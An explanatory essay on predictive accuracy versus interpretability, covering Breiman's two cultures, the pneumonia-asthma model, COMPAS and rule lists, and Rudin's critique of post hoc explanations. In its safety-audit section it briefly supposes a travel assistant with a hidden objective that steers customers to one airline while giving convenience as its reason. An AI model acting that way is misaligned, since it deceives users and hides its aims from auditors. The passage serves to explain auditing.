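# Do accurate predictive AI models need to be interpretable?

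## Predicting an output and explaining what it depends on

A predictive model is a rule that takes in facts about a case and returns a guess about something nobody has yet observed, such as whether a patient will survive, what a house will sell for, or which word comes next in a sentence. Machine learning builds such rules automatically by adjusting a handful to billions of numbers until the guesses fit past cases. The most accurate rules are often impossible for a person to read through and follow. Their developers can measure how often the guesses are right and still have little idea what the guesses depend on.

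This becomes a practical problem when someone has to decide whether a model is safe to use. A hospital may want to know if a risk score depends on something that will change next year. A developer may want to know if training has given a chatbot aims that nobody wanted. An *interpretable model* is one whose whole rule a person can read and follow, such as a short list of rules or a points score, so they can see what its output depends on. For other models they need another way to find out, and people disagree about whether the available ways are good enough. Statisticians were already arguing over a version of this question in 2001.

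### Breiman's two cultures

Leo Breiman left a university post in probability theory, worked for thirteen years as a freelance consultant, and joined the statistics department at Berkeley in 1980. His consulting clients wanted predictions. In one project, he tried to forecast the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables, but the project failed because the forecasts raised too many false alarms. In another, he used a compound's mass spectrum to predict whether it contained chlorine, and was right 95% of the time. When he returned to academia, he found that journal articles began by assuming an equation for the data, and that hardly anyone checked how well it predicted.

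In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs x into an outcome y. People analyse data for *prediction*, which means saying what y will be for future values of x, and for *information*, which means learning how nature connects y to x. Breiman described two cultures among people who pursue these goals. The data modelling culture assumes that the box contains an equation with random noise, such as a linear regression. It estimates the equation's coefficients and reads them as a description of nature. The algorithmic culture treats the inside of the box as unknown and looks for any function of x that predicts y well on data not used to fit it. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture and 2% to the algorithmic one.

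He objected that conclusions drawn from a data model are about the model, and apply to nature only if the model resembles it. The usual checks are poor at establishing that resemblance. In a simulation with seven inputs, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the data were extremely nonlinear. Several equations can therefore pass these tests even if they differ in which inputs matter.

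Breiman thought predictive accuracy was a better check, but he found that the more accurate models were harder to interpret. He gave decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which grow a hundred or so trees on randomly altered versions of the data and combine their votes, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. On a letter-recognition data set, the forest's error was 3.4%, compared with 12.4% for a single tree, though on a diabetes data set the error fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%. He advised people to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". He also made the stronger claim that a more accurate model gives more reliable information about nature, even when nobody can interpret it.

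Breiman's main example was a set of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables recorded for each. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression, the standard data model, reduced this to 17.4%, and judging by its coefficients, variables 7 and 11 were the important ones. A regression on those two alone had an error of 22.9%, which is worse than predicting survival for everyone. The random forest had an error of 12.3%. To find out which variables the forest relied on, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among the patients each tree had not been trained on, and recorded how much the error rose. It rose most for variables 12 and 17. A forest using either one alone had an error of 14.3%, and using both did no better.

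So the accurate model revealed something the regression had missed. But variables 12 and 17 are highly correlated, and either can replace the other as a predictor. The forest's accuracy is no reason to think the disease works through 12 rather than 17, or through either of them.

### The replies

In a comment printed with the paper, David Cox, who had invented the most widely used model for survival data, disagreed with its main argument. He accepted that a purely empirical black box may be the better choice when the cases to predict closely resemble those already observed, and gave short-term economic forecasting and real-time flood forecasting as likely examples. But much prediction concerns cases unlike those already observed, such as how the epidemic of variant CJD will develop in Britain, or what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors cut the medical use of X-rays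 by a tenth. No held-back sample of existing data can answer the X-ray question, because nobody has yet made the cut. Cox thought that such predictions become increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

Breiman quoted this passage in his rejoinder and agreed with it. But he disagreed with Cox about how much of statistics it covers, because he saw problems in genetics, astronomy and image recognition for which nobody could write down a credible equation.

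Bradley Efron, the other leading critic, objected that prediction alone is seldom enough. A post office only needs a method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but the doctor who collected the hepatitis data also wanted to understand hepatitis. Efron asked in what sense variable 12, 17 or 19 was "important". Breiman answered that the question had puzzled him for years. If a variable's importance is the accuracy lost by deleting it, two highly correlated variables can both look unimportant, because deleting either one alone doesn't reduce accuracy. Breiman had a working definition of importance but said there was still no satisfactory theoretical one.

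### Explaining and predicting as separate jobs

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, distinguished explanatory modelling, which uses statistical models to test causal explanations, from predictive modelling, which uses any model or algorithm to predict new observations. Explanatory modellers use the fitted function to represent a causal one, build it from theory, test existing hypotheses with it, and try to keep it free of systematic error. Predictive modellers can rely on association, let the data shape the function, and accept some systematic error if the predictions improve.

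Prediction and explanation even call for different inputs. The type of barrel may help to explain a wine's quality, but it can't help someone predict that quality while the grapes are still on the vine. In Netflix's contest for better predictions of film ratings, a leading team found that facts about actors and directors did not improve its well-tuned models. Knowing which films a user had rated did help, regardless of the ratings, though nobody would say that this causes a person's taste.

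Shmueli treats explanatory power and predictive power as two dimensions. Every model has some amount of each, and a high level of one doesn't guarantee anything about the other. Two small regressions show how much they can differ.

**Two rules with nearly the same error.** Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.99. Suppose that nature uses only x₁:

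y = x₁ + noise, where the noise has variance 1.

The true coefficients on x₁ and x₂ are (1, 0). Predicting y with x₁ therefore gives a mean squared error of 1.00, all of it noise. The rule (0, 1) predicts y with x₂ instead. Its error is the noise plus the average squared gap between the two inputs, which is 2 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02, for a total of 1.02. Someone comparing the two rules case by case would need around 800 test cases before the difference in error was two standard errors from zero.

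But if only x₁ goes up by one unit, the true rule's prediction rises by one and the other rule's does not change. If only x₂ goes up, the reverse happens. For example, x₁ could be the dose of a drug that a patient swallowed and x₂ the dose that a nurse wrote on the chart. The charted dose is nearly as good as the actual dose for predicting recovery, but it is useless for deciding what to do, because correcting the chart does not help the patient recover.

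Forecasting textbooks quoted by Shmueli say that correlation between inputs doesn't harm prediction and is a problem only for someone who wants to know what each input contributes. This is true as long as the correlation lasts. If the nurses became careless and the two inputs stopped correlating altogether, the error of the rule (0, 1) would rise from 1.02 to 3.00, while the true rule's error would stay at 1.00.

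**A false model that predicts better.** In the first example both rules came ready-made. Usually an analyst has to estimate the coefficients, and estimates from few cases are unreliable. The expected squared error of a prediction is then a sum:

expected error = noise variance + bias² + variance of the estimate.

Bias is the systematic error that comes from using the wrong form of model. The last term is the error that comes from estimating the model from a limited sample. Suppose that both inputs matter and are uncorrelated, the noise variance is again 1, the true coefficient of x₂ is 0.1, and the analyst has 25 cases. Leaving x₂ out adds a squared bias of 0.1² = 0.01. Keeping it means estimating one more coefficient, which adds about 1/25 = 0.04. The expected error is about 1.08 with both inputs and about 1.05 with x₁ alone, so the model that wrongly omits x₂ predicts better.

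The two models predict equally well at 100 cases, and with more data the true model predicts better. Shmueli gives the general condition. For a single input, it is roughly that dropping the input improves prediction when the noise variance exceeds n × β² × (1 − r²), where n is the number of cases, β the true coefficient and r the correlation between the inputs. At a correlation of 0.99 the factor (1 − r²) is only 0.02, so with 25 cases, dropping an input with a true coefficient as large as 1.4 would improve prediction. Choosing a model by its accuracy can therefore exclude a strong cause if another variable in the data is closely correlated with it.

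Nineteen years after his comment, Efron (2020) gave evidence against Breiman's stronger claim in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution*. He trained a random forest to distinguish prostate cancer patients from healthy men by the activity of 6,033 genes. The study had 102 men, half for training and half for testing, and the forest classified 50 of the 51 test cases correctly using 348 of the genes. Efron removed those 348 genes and trained a second forest, which made no errors using 364 others. He removed those too, and a third forest made one error.

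Efron calls deciding which inputs matter *attribution*, and he argues that it is much harder than prediction. In an idealised version of the gene study with N useless genes, accurate prediction needs on the order of √N useful genes, while attribution needs on the order of N. The forests did show that a great many genes are weakly associated with prostate cancer. But a reader who mistook the first forest's list for the genes behind the disease could not have discovered the mistake from the forest's near-perfect accuracy.

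The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2020) is more relaxed and thinks that separating the fitting of data from its interpretation has "withstood the test of time". Researchers first use a causal model to decide which quantities to estimate and how to avoid bias. They can then use an unreadable algorithm to make the estimates and the causal model to interpret them. This seems sensible where a causal model exists, but the causal model explains the subject under study, while the algorithm remains unreadable.

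### Three things to explain

Pearl's proposal shows that "explaining" a prediction can mean at least three different tasks, which people who argue about interpretability often run together.

*Explaining the world* means describing how the outcome is related to the inputs in nature, which is the main concern of Cox, Shmueli and Pearl. *Explaining the function* means describing how the model's output varies with its inputs, whether or not nature works that way. *Explaining the mechanism* means describing the steps the model takes to compute its output.

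The rule (0, 1) has a different explanation in each sense. In the world, recovery depends on the dose swallowed. The function outputs the dose on the chart and ignores the dose swallowed. The mechanism can't be determined from the function alone. One program might copy the number from the chart, and another might look up past patients with similar charts and average their results. If the two programs gave the same output for every possible input, they would have the same function but different mechanisms.

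Breiman's shuffling test shows which inputs a model's function depends on. For the rule (0, 1), shuffling x₂ raises the error from 1.02 to 3.00 and shuffling x₁ changes nothing, so the test correctly identifies x₂ as the only input the rule uses. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the chart heals patients. Breiman used the test on the hepatitis data to learn about hepatitis, which requires the further assumption that the forest's function resembles nature's. High accuracy is only weak evidence for that assumption when the inputs are correlated.

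The test is also a *post hoc explanation*, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Such an account can be wrong about the model, and it is called *faithful* if it matches what the model does or computes. A faithful explanation of the rule (0, 1) mentions only the chart. An explanation that attributed the output to the dose would seem more plausible to a doctor but would be less faithful.

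Writing out a model's full mechanism does not explain it. Anyone with a random forest can print all its trees, but Breiman, who invented the method, called tracing a vote of a hundred trees "a Herculean task".

### What a safety audit looks for

A *safety audit* investigates whether a model has faults or is likely to behave in ways that would make it dangerous or unacceptable to use. It covers circumstances that the model's developers did not test. In a *black-box audit*, the auditor can only choose the model's inputs and record its outputs. In a *white-box audit*, she can also examine the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce a particular output.

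Black-box access lets an auditor test a model's function directly by querying it. Trying every input would reveal the function completely, but in practice she can try only a tiny fraction, so she may miss a rare fault even after many queries. White-box access lets her inspect the mechanism, but the difficulty Breiman met with his random forests is many times greater in a large neural network. She also needs knowledge of the world to judge what she finds. For example, she may find that a risk score depends on the nurse's chart, but whether this is dangerous depends on how hospitals keep charts.

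Some audits look for a *hidden objective*, which is an aim that shapes a model's outputs, that its developers did not intend, and that the model does not disclose. For example, a travel assistant might steer customers to one airline whenever fares are close and give convenience as its reason. "Aim" here means that the assistant's outputs favour a certain result across many different requests, and that knowing this result helps predict its next recommendation. The term need not imply that the program wants anything.

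A *prediction-only model* returns predictions without explaining how it reached them. The term describes a model's output, whereas "trained only to predict" describes what its training rewarded, and a model can fit either description without the other. A language model trained only to continue text will produce paragraphs of reasons for its answers if asked, though those reasons may not be faithful. A program that returns only a number, its estimate of how much a customer will like a film, may have been rewarded in training for keeping customers watching, so the bare number is not evidence that its developers rewarded only accuracy.

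### Why an accuracy score leaves the question open

An accuracy score is an average. In Breiman's glossary, a model's error is its expected loss on new cases from the same distribution as the training data, and a test set estimates that quantity. An auditor can therefore learn from the score only how the model performs on average, and only for cases from that distribution.

Efron's prostate study shows how much a model's error can rise when the test cases differ systematically from the training cases. Efron first divided the 102 men at random, then divided them again by identity number, using the low numbers for training and the high numbers for testing. The forest's error rose from 2% to 24%, and that of boosting, another leading method, rose from 4% to 28%. Efron was not sure why, but he suspected that the researchers had enrolled the men in numerical order and that their procedures had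 changed slightly over time. A random division spreads such changes evenly over both halves and so, he writes, is "guaranteed to hide any drift effects".

He also built an artificial case in which the cause is known. Each of 200 genes distinguishes treated from untreated subjects only during occasional 30-day periods. A random forest had an error rate of 19% when the test days were picked at random from a 400-day run, but about 45%, not much better than tossing a coin, when the test days were the last 80.

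Readable models can also lose accuracy on later data. A logistic regression for predicting deaths among very sick newborns had an error of 20% in the year its data came from and 22% in the next. Efron conjectures that algorithms that combine many weak signals are more vulnerable to this loss, but his examples do not establish this.

How much this matters depends on what the score is used for. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, looks back on the debate and sides with Cox and Efron. He grants that in many technological and business settings it is reasonable to assume that new cases will resemble the test cases, but he finds the assumption "staggeringly strange" in most scientific ones. Safety audits seem to resemble the scientific settings, because auditors have to consider conditions that nobody has sampled. A better test set helps with changes that somebody anticipated. Breiman held out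 the last two years of data to test his ozone forecasts. This was a harder test than a random sample of days would have been, but it covered only the changes that occurred in those two years.

Average scores can hide faults even when nothing changes. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time, except on one kind of input that turns up once in 10,000 cases, where it is always wrong. Its overall accuracy is 98.99%, only a hundredth of a percentage point lower than it would be without the fault. Over a million cases, the fault causes about a hundred failures, possibly all affecting the same sort of people. The travel assistant's bias would be even harder to detect this way. If it favours its airline only when two fares are within a pound of each other, a test of how cheaply it books flights will show a loss of at most a pound on some bookings.

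## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients low-risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. Home care was cheaper and usually more comfortable for patients with mild pneumonia. The group's most accurate models were neural networks, which compute a risk from a patient's details through layers of weighted sums. But the group decided not to use them on patients, because a more readable model had produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

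The account of that decision comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Rich Caruana had worked on the original project about twenty years earlier.

### Choosing who could go home

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals. Each record held 46 facts about the patient, such as age, blood pressure and whether they had asthma. About 11% of the patients died. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 records and tested them on the other 4,352.

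Since the aim was to send people home, the group looked at the patients each model predicted would survive and counted how many had died. Among the roughly 30% of patients the models rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died. Across the whole range the group examined, the eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, which is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The neural network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on the hospital data.

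They also cite a much larger gap between the network and logistic regression, 0.86 against 0.77, from a second data set. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) describes that data set, which covered 2,287 patients, some of whom had been at home throughout. The models predicted severe complications and certain intensive-care admissions as well as deaths. The gap probably overstates the network's advantage. Logistic regression scored 0.774 when trained on 1,601 cases but 0.829 when trained on 800, and the researchers suspected that their method of choosing its variables caused the lower score. A rule-based model scored 0.851, not significantly different from the network's 0.863.

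The asthma rule came from the project's rule-learning program. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) explains that the program searched the records for "if... then" rules. One example classes a patient as low-risk if they are under 23 and their blood oxygen is above a certain level. A second program then chose a subset of the rules, with a heavier penalty for a patient who was classed as low-risk but died than for one who was classed as high-risk but survived.

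On one of the data sets, the program learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Caruana and colleagues say the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining it without the asthma patients or removing asthma from its inputs. But they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody would notice. If pregnant women also received unusually intensive treatment, for example, the network might recommend sending them home. The researchers therefore went ahead only with models they could interpret. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could find the weight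 on asthma and change it.

### Why acting on a correct prediction was dangerous

A model trained on hospital records predicts what happens to patients under the care that hospitals gave them. Its prediction for a patient is an average over the possible treatments:

risk of death = sum over treatments of (chance of getting the treatment × risk of death with it).

If the hospital uses the prediction to change who gets which treatment, the first factor changes and the old average no longer applies. Caruana and colleagues don't give death rates for asthma patients with and without intensive care, so the rates below, for patients whose pneumonia looks mild, are invented.

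| Invented death rates | Under existing care | If treated at home |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 1% (intensive care) | 8% |
| No asthma | 2% (ordinary ward) | 2% |

An accurate model will predict a 1% risk of death for the asthma patients and 2% for the others. If the researchers test it on another 1,000 asthma patients from the same hospitals, about 10 will die, as it predicted.

If the hospital sent home everyone whose predicted risk was 1% or less, which is close to what the project's clinicians had in mind, the next 1,000 asthma patients would go home and about 80 of them would die. The patients without asthma would stay in hospital, although they would have done just as well at home. David Cox raised this difficulty with his X-ray example.

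The project's researchers understood this in general terms. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote that a model trained only on hospital patients had "in reality" learned to predict the risk of dying in hospital. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues stated the necessary assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, but this did not hold for the asthma patients.

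The same assumption appears in the 2005 study. The network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and only five of them had a dire outcome. On this basis, Cooper and colleagues estimated that hospitals could save about $1.5 billion a year. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and the researchers acknowledged that nobody knew how those patients would have done at home.

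Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would be the direct way to find out, but the 1997 paper rejects this as unethical because some severely ill patients would be sent home. The group planned instead to use records of patients treated at home and in hospital to predict separately for each kind of care. This would help, but doctors tend to keep sicker patients in hospital, so a model that compares the two groups has to account for everything that influenced the doctors' choice.

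### A model made of readable curves

Caruana and colleagues went back to the hospital data with a *generalised additive model*. Logistic regression gives each input a weight, so the input's effect on the risk score is a straight line. An additive model lets each input have a curve of any shape:

score = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆).

The score is the logarithm of the odds of death, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns it into a probability. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds about 0.35 and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. A patient with both, and nothing else that changed the score, would score about −0.85, which is a risk of about 30%.

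The researchers built the curves from many small decision trees. They then added terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs. Each of these terms can be drawn as a coloured map, and one map showed that cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients. A doctor could look at a graph of each of the finished model's 56 terms.

They also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. The table gives the AUC for both tasks.

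| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

On these tasks, the additive model performed almost as well as the black boxes. The comparison leaves out the neural network from the 1990s, but that network had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, so the additive model probably comes close to it. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues more generally that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start.

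The readmission model is harder to call interpretable because it has more than 4,000 terms. To explain it, the researchers took three patients and showed the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. A doctor can check a single prediction this way but is unlikely to read the whole model.

The pneumonia model learned the asthma pattern again. This time the researchers could set the asthma term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. They noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. They suspected this was because these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care, but had not confirmed it.

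The graph for heart rate also exposed a quirk in the data. The curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Heart rates that were normal or had not been measured were recorded as zero, which was the case for 91% of the patients.

### What found the fault

The rule learner made the asthma pattern visible, but to see the problem, someone still had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Without that knowledge, a reader would have had no more reason to question this rule than the one about patients under 23. To explain the rule, the researchers also needed to know where hospitals sent asthma patients, which was not among the 46 inputs.

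The original project had two kinds of readable model, rules and a logistic regression, but according to Caruana and colleagues it missed similar patterns for lung disease and chest pain. This may be partly because the rule sets were so large. In the 1997 study they contained between 90 and 427 rules, so a person could easily read any one rule but would have struggled to check them all.

Doctors are also more likely to notice a reversed effect than one that is too small. Suppose that intensive care had cut the asthma patients' death rate from 8% to 3% rather than to 1%. Since the rate for other patients was 2%, the model would have learned that asthma raises the risk slightly. A doctor would probably have accepted this, although the model's estimate would understate the danger of home treatment by more than half.

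An auditor could probably have found the asthma fault in the neural network by querying it. For each of the 4,352 test records, she could compare the prediction with asthma marked "yes" to the prediction with it marked "no". This would take fewer than 9,000 queries. She would also have to update another input, which counted how many of ten diseases, including asthma, the patient had. Otherwise the altered record would describe an impossible patient.

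She wouldn't have needed to suspect asthma in advance. She could vary each of the 46 inputs in turn and give a doctor the list of effects, much like a set of curves from an additive model. Caruana and colleagues don't report trying this on the network. They thought it had the fault because the rule learner had it. Other researchers have since tested audits that only query the model, using stroke models with deliberately planted flaws.

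But the list would be less complete than the additive model's 56 graphs, which are the entire model and so leave no effects hidden. A neural network can combine its inputs in any way, so asthma might lower the predicted risk only for young patients with a normal temperature. With 46 inputs there are 15,180 combinations of three, before counting the different values each input can take. The project gave up the network because it could contain such hidden effects, and a successful query about asthma would not have ruled them out.

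Neither method reveals causes, although the additive model's graphs completely explain the model's function. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing inputs and retraining the model would change its other curves. Its risk curve for age jumps at 67 and 86. Retirement might explain the first jump, and doctors treating patients over 85 differently might explain the second, but the researchers could not say whether either jump was real.

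### Trust from a track record

Some people who work on medical AI think the demand for explanations goes too far. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) says people often want such systems to explain each recommendation using causal knowledge and principles of the field. He argues that medicine often does without such explanations, and that careful testing can matter more.

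Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, similarly argues in *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (Stanford HAI, 2021) that "judicious testing should be enough" for a predictive model. He says that doctors routinely prescribe about 4,900 drugs and don't fully know how most of them work. They use them because randomised trials have shown that they help. Shah would, however, require causal explanations where a model automatically denies people things like bail or loans.

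The comparison with drugs is a good one, but the pneumonia network hadn't been tested the way drugs are. In a drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and see whether they do better than the others, which tests the action that doctors will later take. The network's test set showed that it could predict deaths while doctors made decisions without it, but not whether patients would do better if doctors used it to decide whom to admit.

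In 1997 Cooper and colleagues suggested a trial that would give a prediction tool to some doctors, chosen at random, and compare their patients with those of other doctors. Their 2005 paper cites a controlled trial of this general kind, with 1,743 pneumonia patients. Doctors who could see the output of a mortality model used fewer hospital resources, and their patients did no worse.

This is much better evidence than an AUC, but a trial of that size could still miss the asthma fault. Suppose that half of the patients, about 870, have doctors who use the tool, and that one in 20 of those patients has mild asthma and is sent home because of the tool. At the invented rates above, this would cause about three extra deaths. If 11% of the group, about 96 patients, would have died anyway, chance alone would typically move the total up or down by nine. The researchers would have to analyze the asthma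 patients separately, and there might be too few of them to show the fault even then.

Shah also thinks that an explanation can do harm. He gives the example of a model that predicts hospital deaths using facts such as a visit from a priest. Doctors who learn this might dismiss the model, since a priest's visit doesn't cause death. But if the model is right nine times out of ten when it predicts that a patient will die within a day, and it is too late for treatment, doctors can still usefully call the family, and Shah says they need only the model's track record to do that.

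He seems to be right about this case. It differs from the asthma case in what people do with the prediction. Calling the family doesn't take away anything that was keeping the patient alive, whereas sending an asthma patient home removes the care that made her low-risk. A doctor who used the priest model to decide when to stop treatment would make the same mistake as a hospital that sent the asthma patients home.

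Whether an explanation improves a doctor's decision may depend on the form it takes. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, note that the form varies with the data and the setting, from highlights on important text to tables of measurements. A table of the inputs behind one asthma patient's score might show that asthma had lowered the patient's predicted risk, and an alert doctor could then overrule the model.

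But seeing how a model works doesn't always make people more alert to its mistakes. In a Microsoft Research experiment described by Stanford HAI, people estimated the prices of New York apartments after seeing a model's prediction. Some also saw how the model calculated it. When an apartment was unusual, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms, those who had seen the calculation were more likely to go along with the model's mistake. Doctors may well behave differently when judging patients, particularly when a prediction contradicts their medical training.

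## Recidivism scores and the readable alternative

The pneumonia researchers gave up a slightly more accurate model because they could not read it. Many American courts, however, use COMPAS, a commercial score that forecasts whether a defendant will reoffend, even though its owner does not publish the calculation. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* that people who rely on such a score implicitly assume that no transparent model would be accurate enough. Researchers can test this assumption because journalists obtained the scores of thousands of people in one Florida county and matched them with records of later arrests.

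### COMPAS and the 2016 dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) dates from the 1990s and belongs to Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, defendants answer 137 questions after arrest, including whether a parent has ever been in jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. The software gives one score from 1 to 10 for the risk of any new offence and another for violent offences. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

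In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica compared defendants' COMPAS scores with their arrests in the two years after they were scored. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives results for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. If a medium or high score counts as a forecast of a new arrest, COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Predicting that nobody would be arrested again would have been right 55% of the time.

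| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not arrested again, share rated medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again, share rated low | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated medium or high, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the error rates in the two middle rows that the score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Defenders of the score can cite the last row, because a medium or high rating meant much the same thing for both groups. When one group has a higher rearrest rate, an imperfect score generally can't equalise the last row and both error rates at once.

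These figures don't show whether the formula uses race. Northpointe told ProPublica that the formula includes factors such as education and employment, but kept the specific calculation secret.

### Three rules and two inputs

Angelino and colleagues, a group that included Cynthia Rudin, used the Broward data to look for a readable model that was as accurate as COMPAS. Their program, CORELS, produced this one:

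1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

Lists of this kind were right on average 66.5% of the time on cases held back from training, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS.

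CORELS chooses the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so the program builds them up one rule at a time. For each unfinished list, it calculates a score that no completed version could beat. If that score is worse than that of the best complete list found so far, the program discards the unfinished list and every list that begins with it. When no candidates remain, it has proved that its list is the best one for the training data, given the conditions it was allowed to use. The search took less than a minute on the Broward data.

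Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that an even simpler model, a regression using only age and the number of previous convictions, did almost as well as COMPAS. Its errors were about as unequal between Black and white defendants as those of COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also asked 400 people online to judge defendants from short descriptions containing seven facts, and these people were right about 62% of the time. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that a logistic regression given the same seven facts was right 66.6% of the time, and COMPAS 65.4%.

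Dressel and Farid contrasted their model's two inputs with COMPAS's 137. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant replied that most of the 137 items measure a defendant's needs and don't enter the risk score. The correction is fair, but it doesn't make the score more accurate.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, reported an important mistake in how ProPublica assembled its two-year data, which many later studies reused. This is a reason to be careful with these results, though the mistake probably matters less for comparisons between models, since they were all tested on the same records, than for the rearrest rates.

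The percentage of correct forecasts is also a crude measure. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment on the same data and got similar results, with 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for a logistic regression. They then used records from two other places and gave their regressions ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. The percentage of correct forecasts hardly changed, but the regressions became better at ranking people by risk. So two inputs may not be enough for a court that wants to rank defendants, although the better model was still a logistic regression.

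COMPAS is also an odd choice for testing whether accuracy requires complexity, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if equivant published it. Beating it mainly shows that keeping the model secret doesn't make it more accurate. Random forests are a better test because they are too complicated to read. Angelino and colleagues report that their rule lists matched the accuracy of such methods on the Broward data.

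Anyone who reads the list can see that it doesn't mention race, and that it predicts a new arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no record. They can object to that prediction. But the list relies heavily on prior offences, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* warns that arrests are only a proxy for behaviour. Police may arrest people at different rates for the same behaviour, depending on where they live. A reader needs to know about local policing to judge the third rule, just as the pneumonia researchers needed to know where hospitals sent asthma patients.

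### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

A common compromise is to keep the opaque model and use a separate method to explain it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against this. The explanation is usually a *surrogate*, a simpler, written-out model fitted to reproduce the original model's outputs. If the surrogate always matched the original, people could use it instead. But a surrogate that agrees with the original in, say, 90% of cases misdescribes it in the other 10%, and a defendant can't tell whether his case is one of them.

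Even when a surrogate's outputs match the original model's, it may use different inputs. Rudin thinks ProPublica overlooked this when its reporters fitted a regression to the COMPAS scores. They found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and that it may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

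An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a score depends only on age, and is 9 for people aged 20 and 3 for people aged 40 or 60. Group A contains 20-year-olds and 60-year-olds, and everyone in group B is 40. An analyst who fits a straight line for age and an adjustment for group will get

score = 6 − 0.15 × (age − 40), minus 3 for members of group B.

This surrogate reproduces every score in the data, but it attributes three points to group membership, which the real score ignores. A single query about a 20-year-old in group B would expose the error, because the real score would be 9 and the surrogate's 6. Outsiders may be unable to run such a query on a proprietary model, so Rudin's reply doesn't establish that COMPAS ignores race either.

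Other explanations are too incomplete to be of much use. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a husky, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. A developer can also design a post hoc explanation to mislead.

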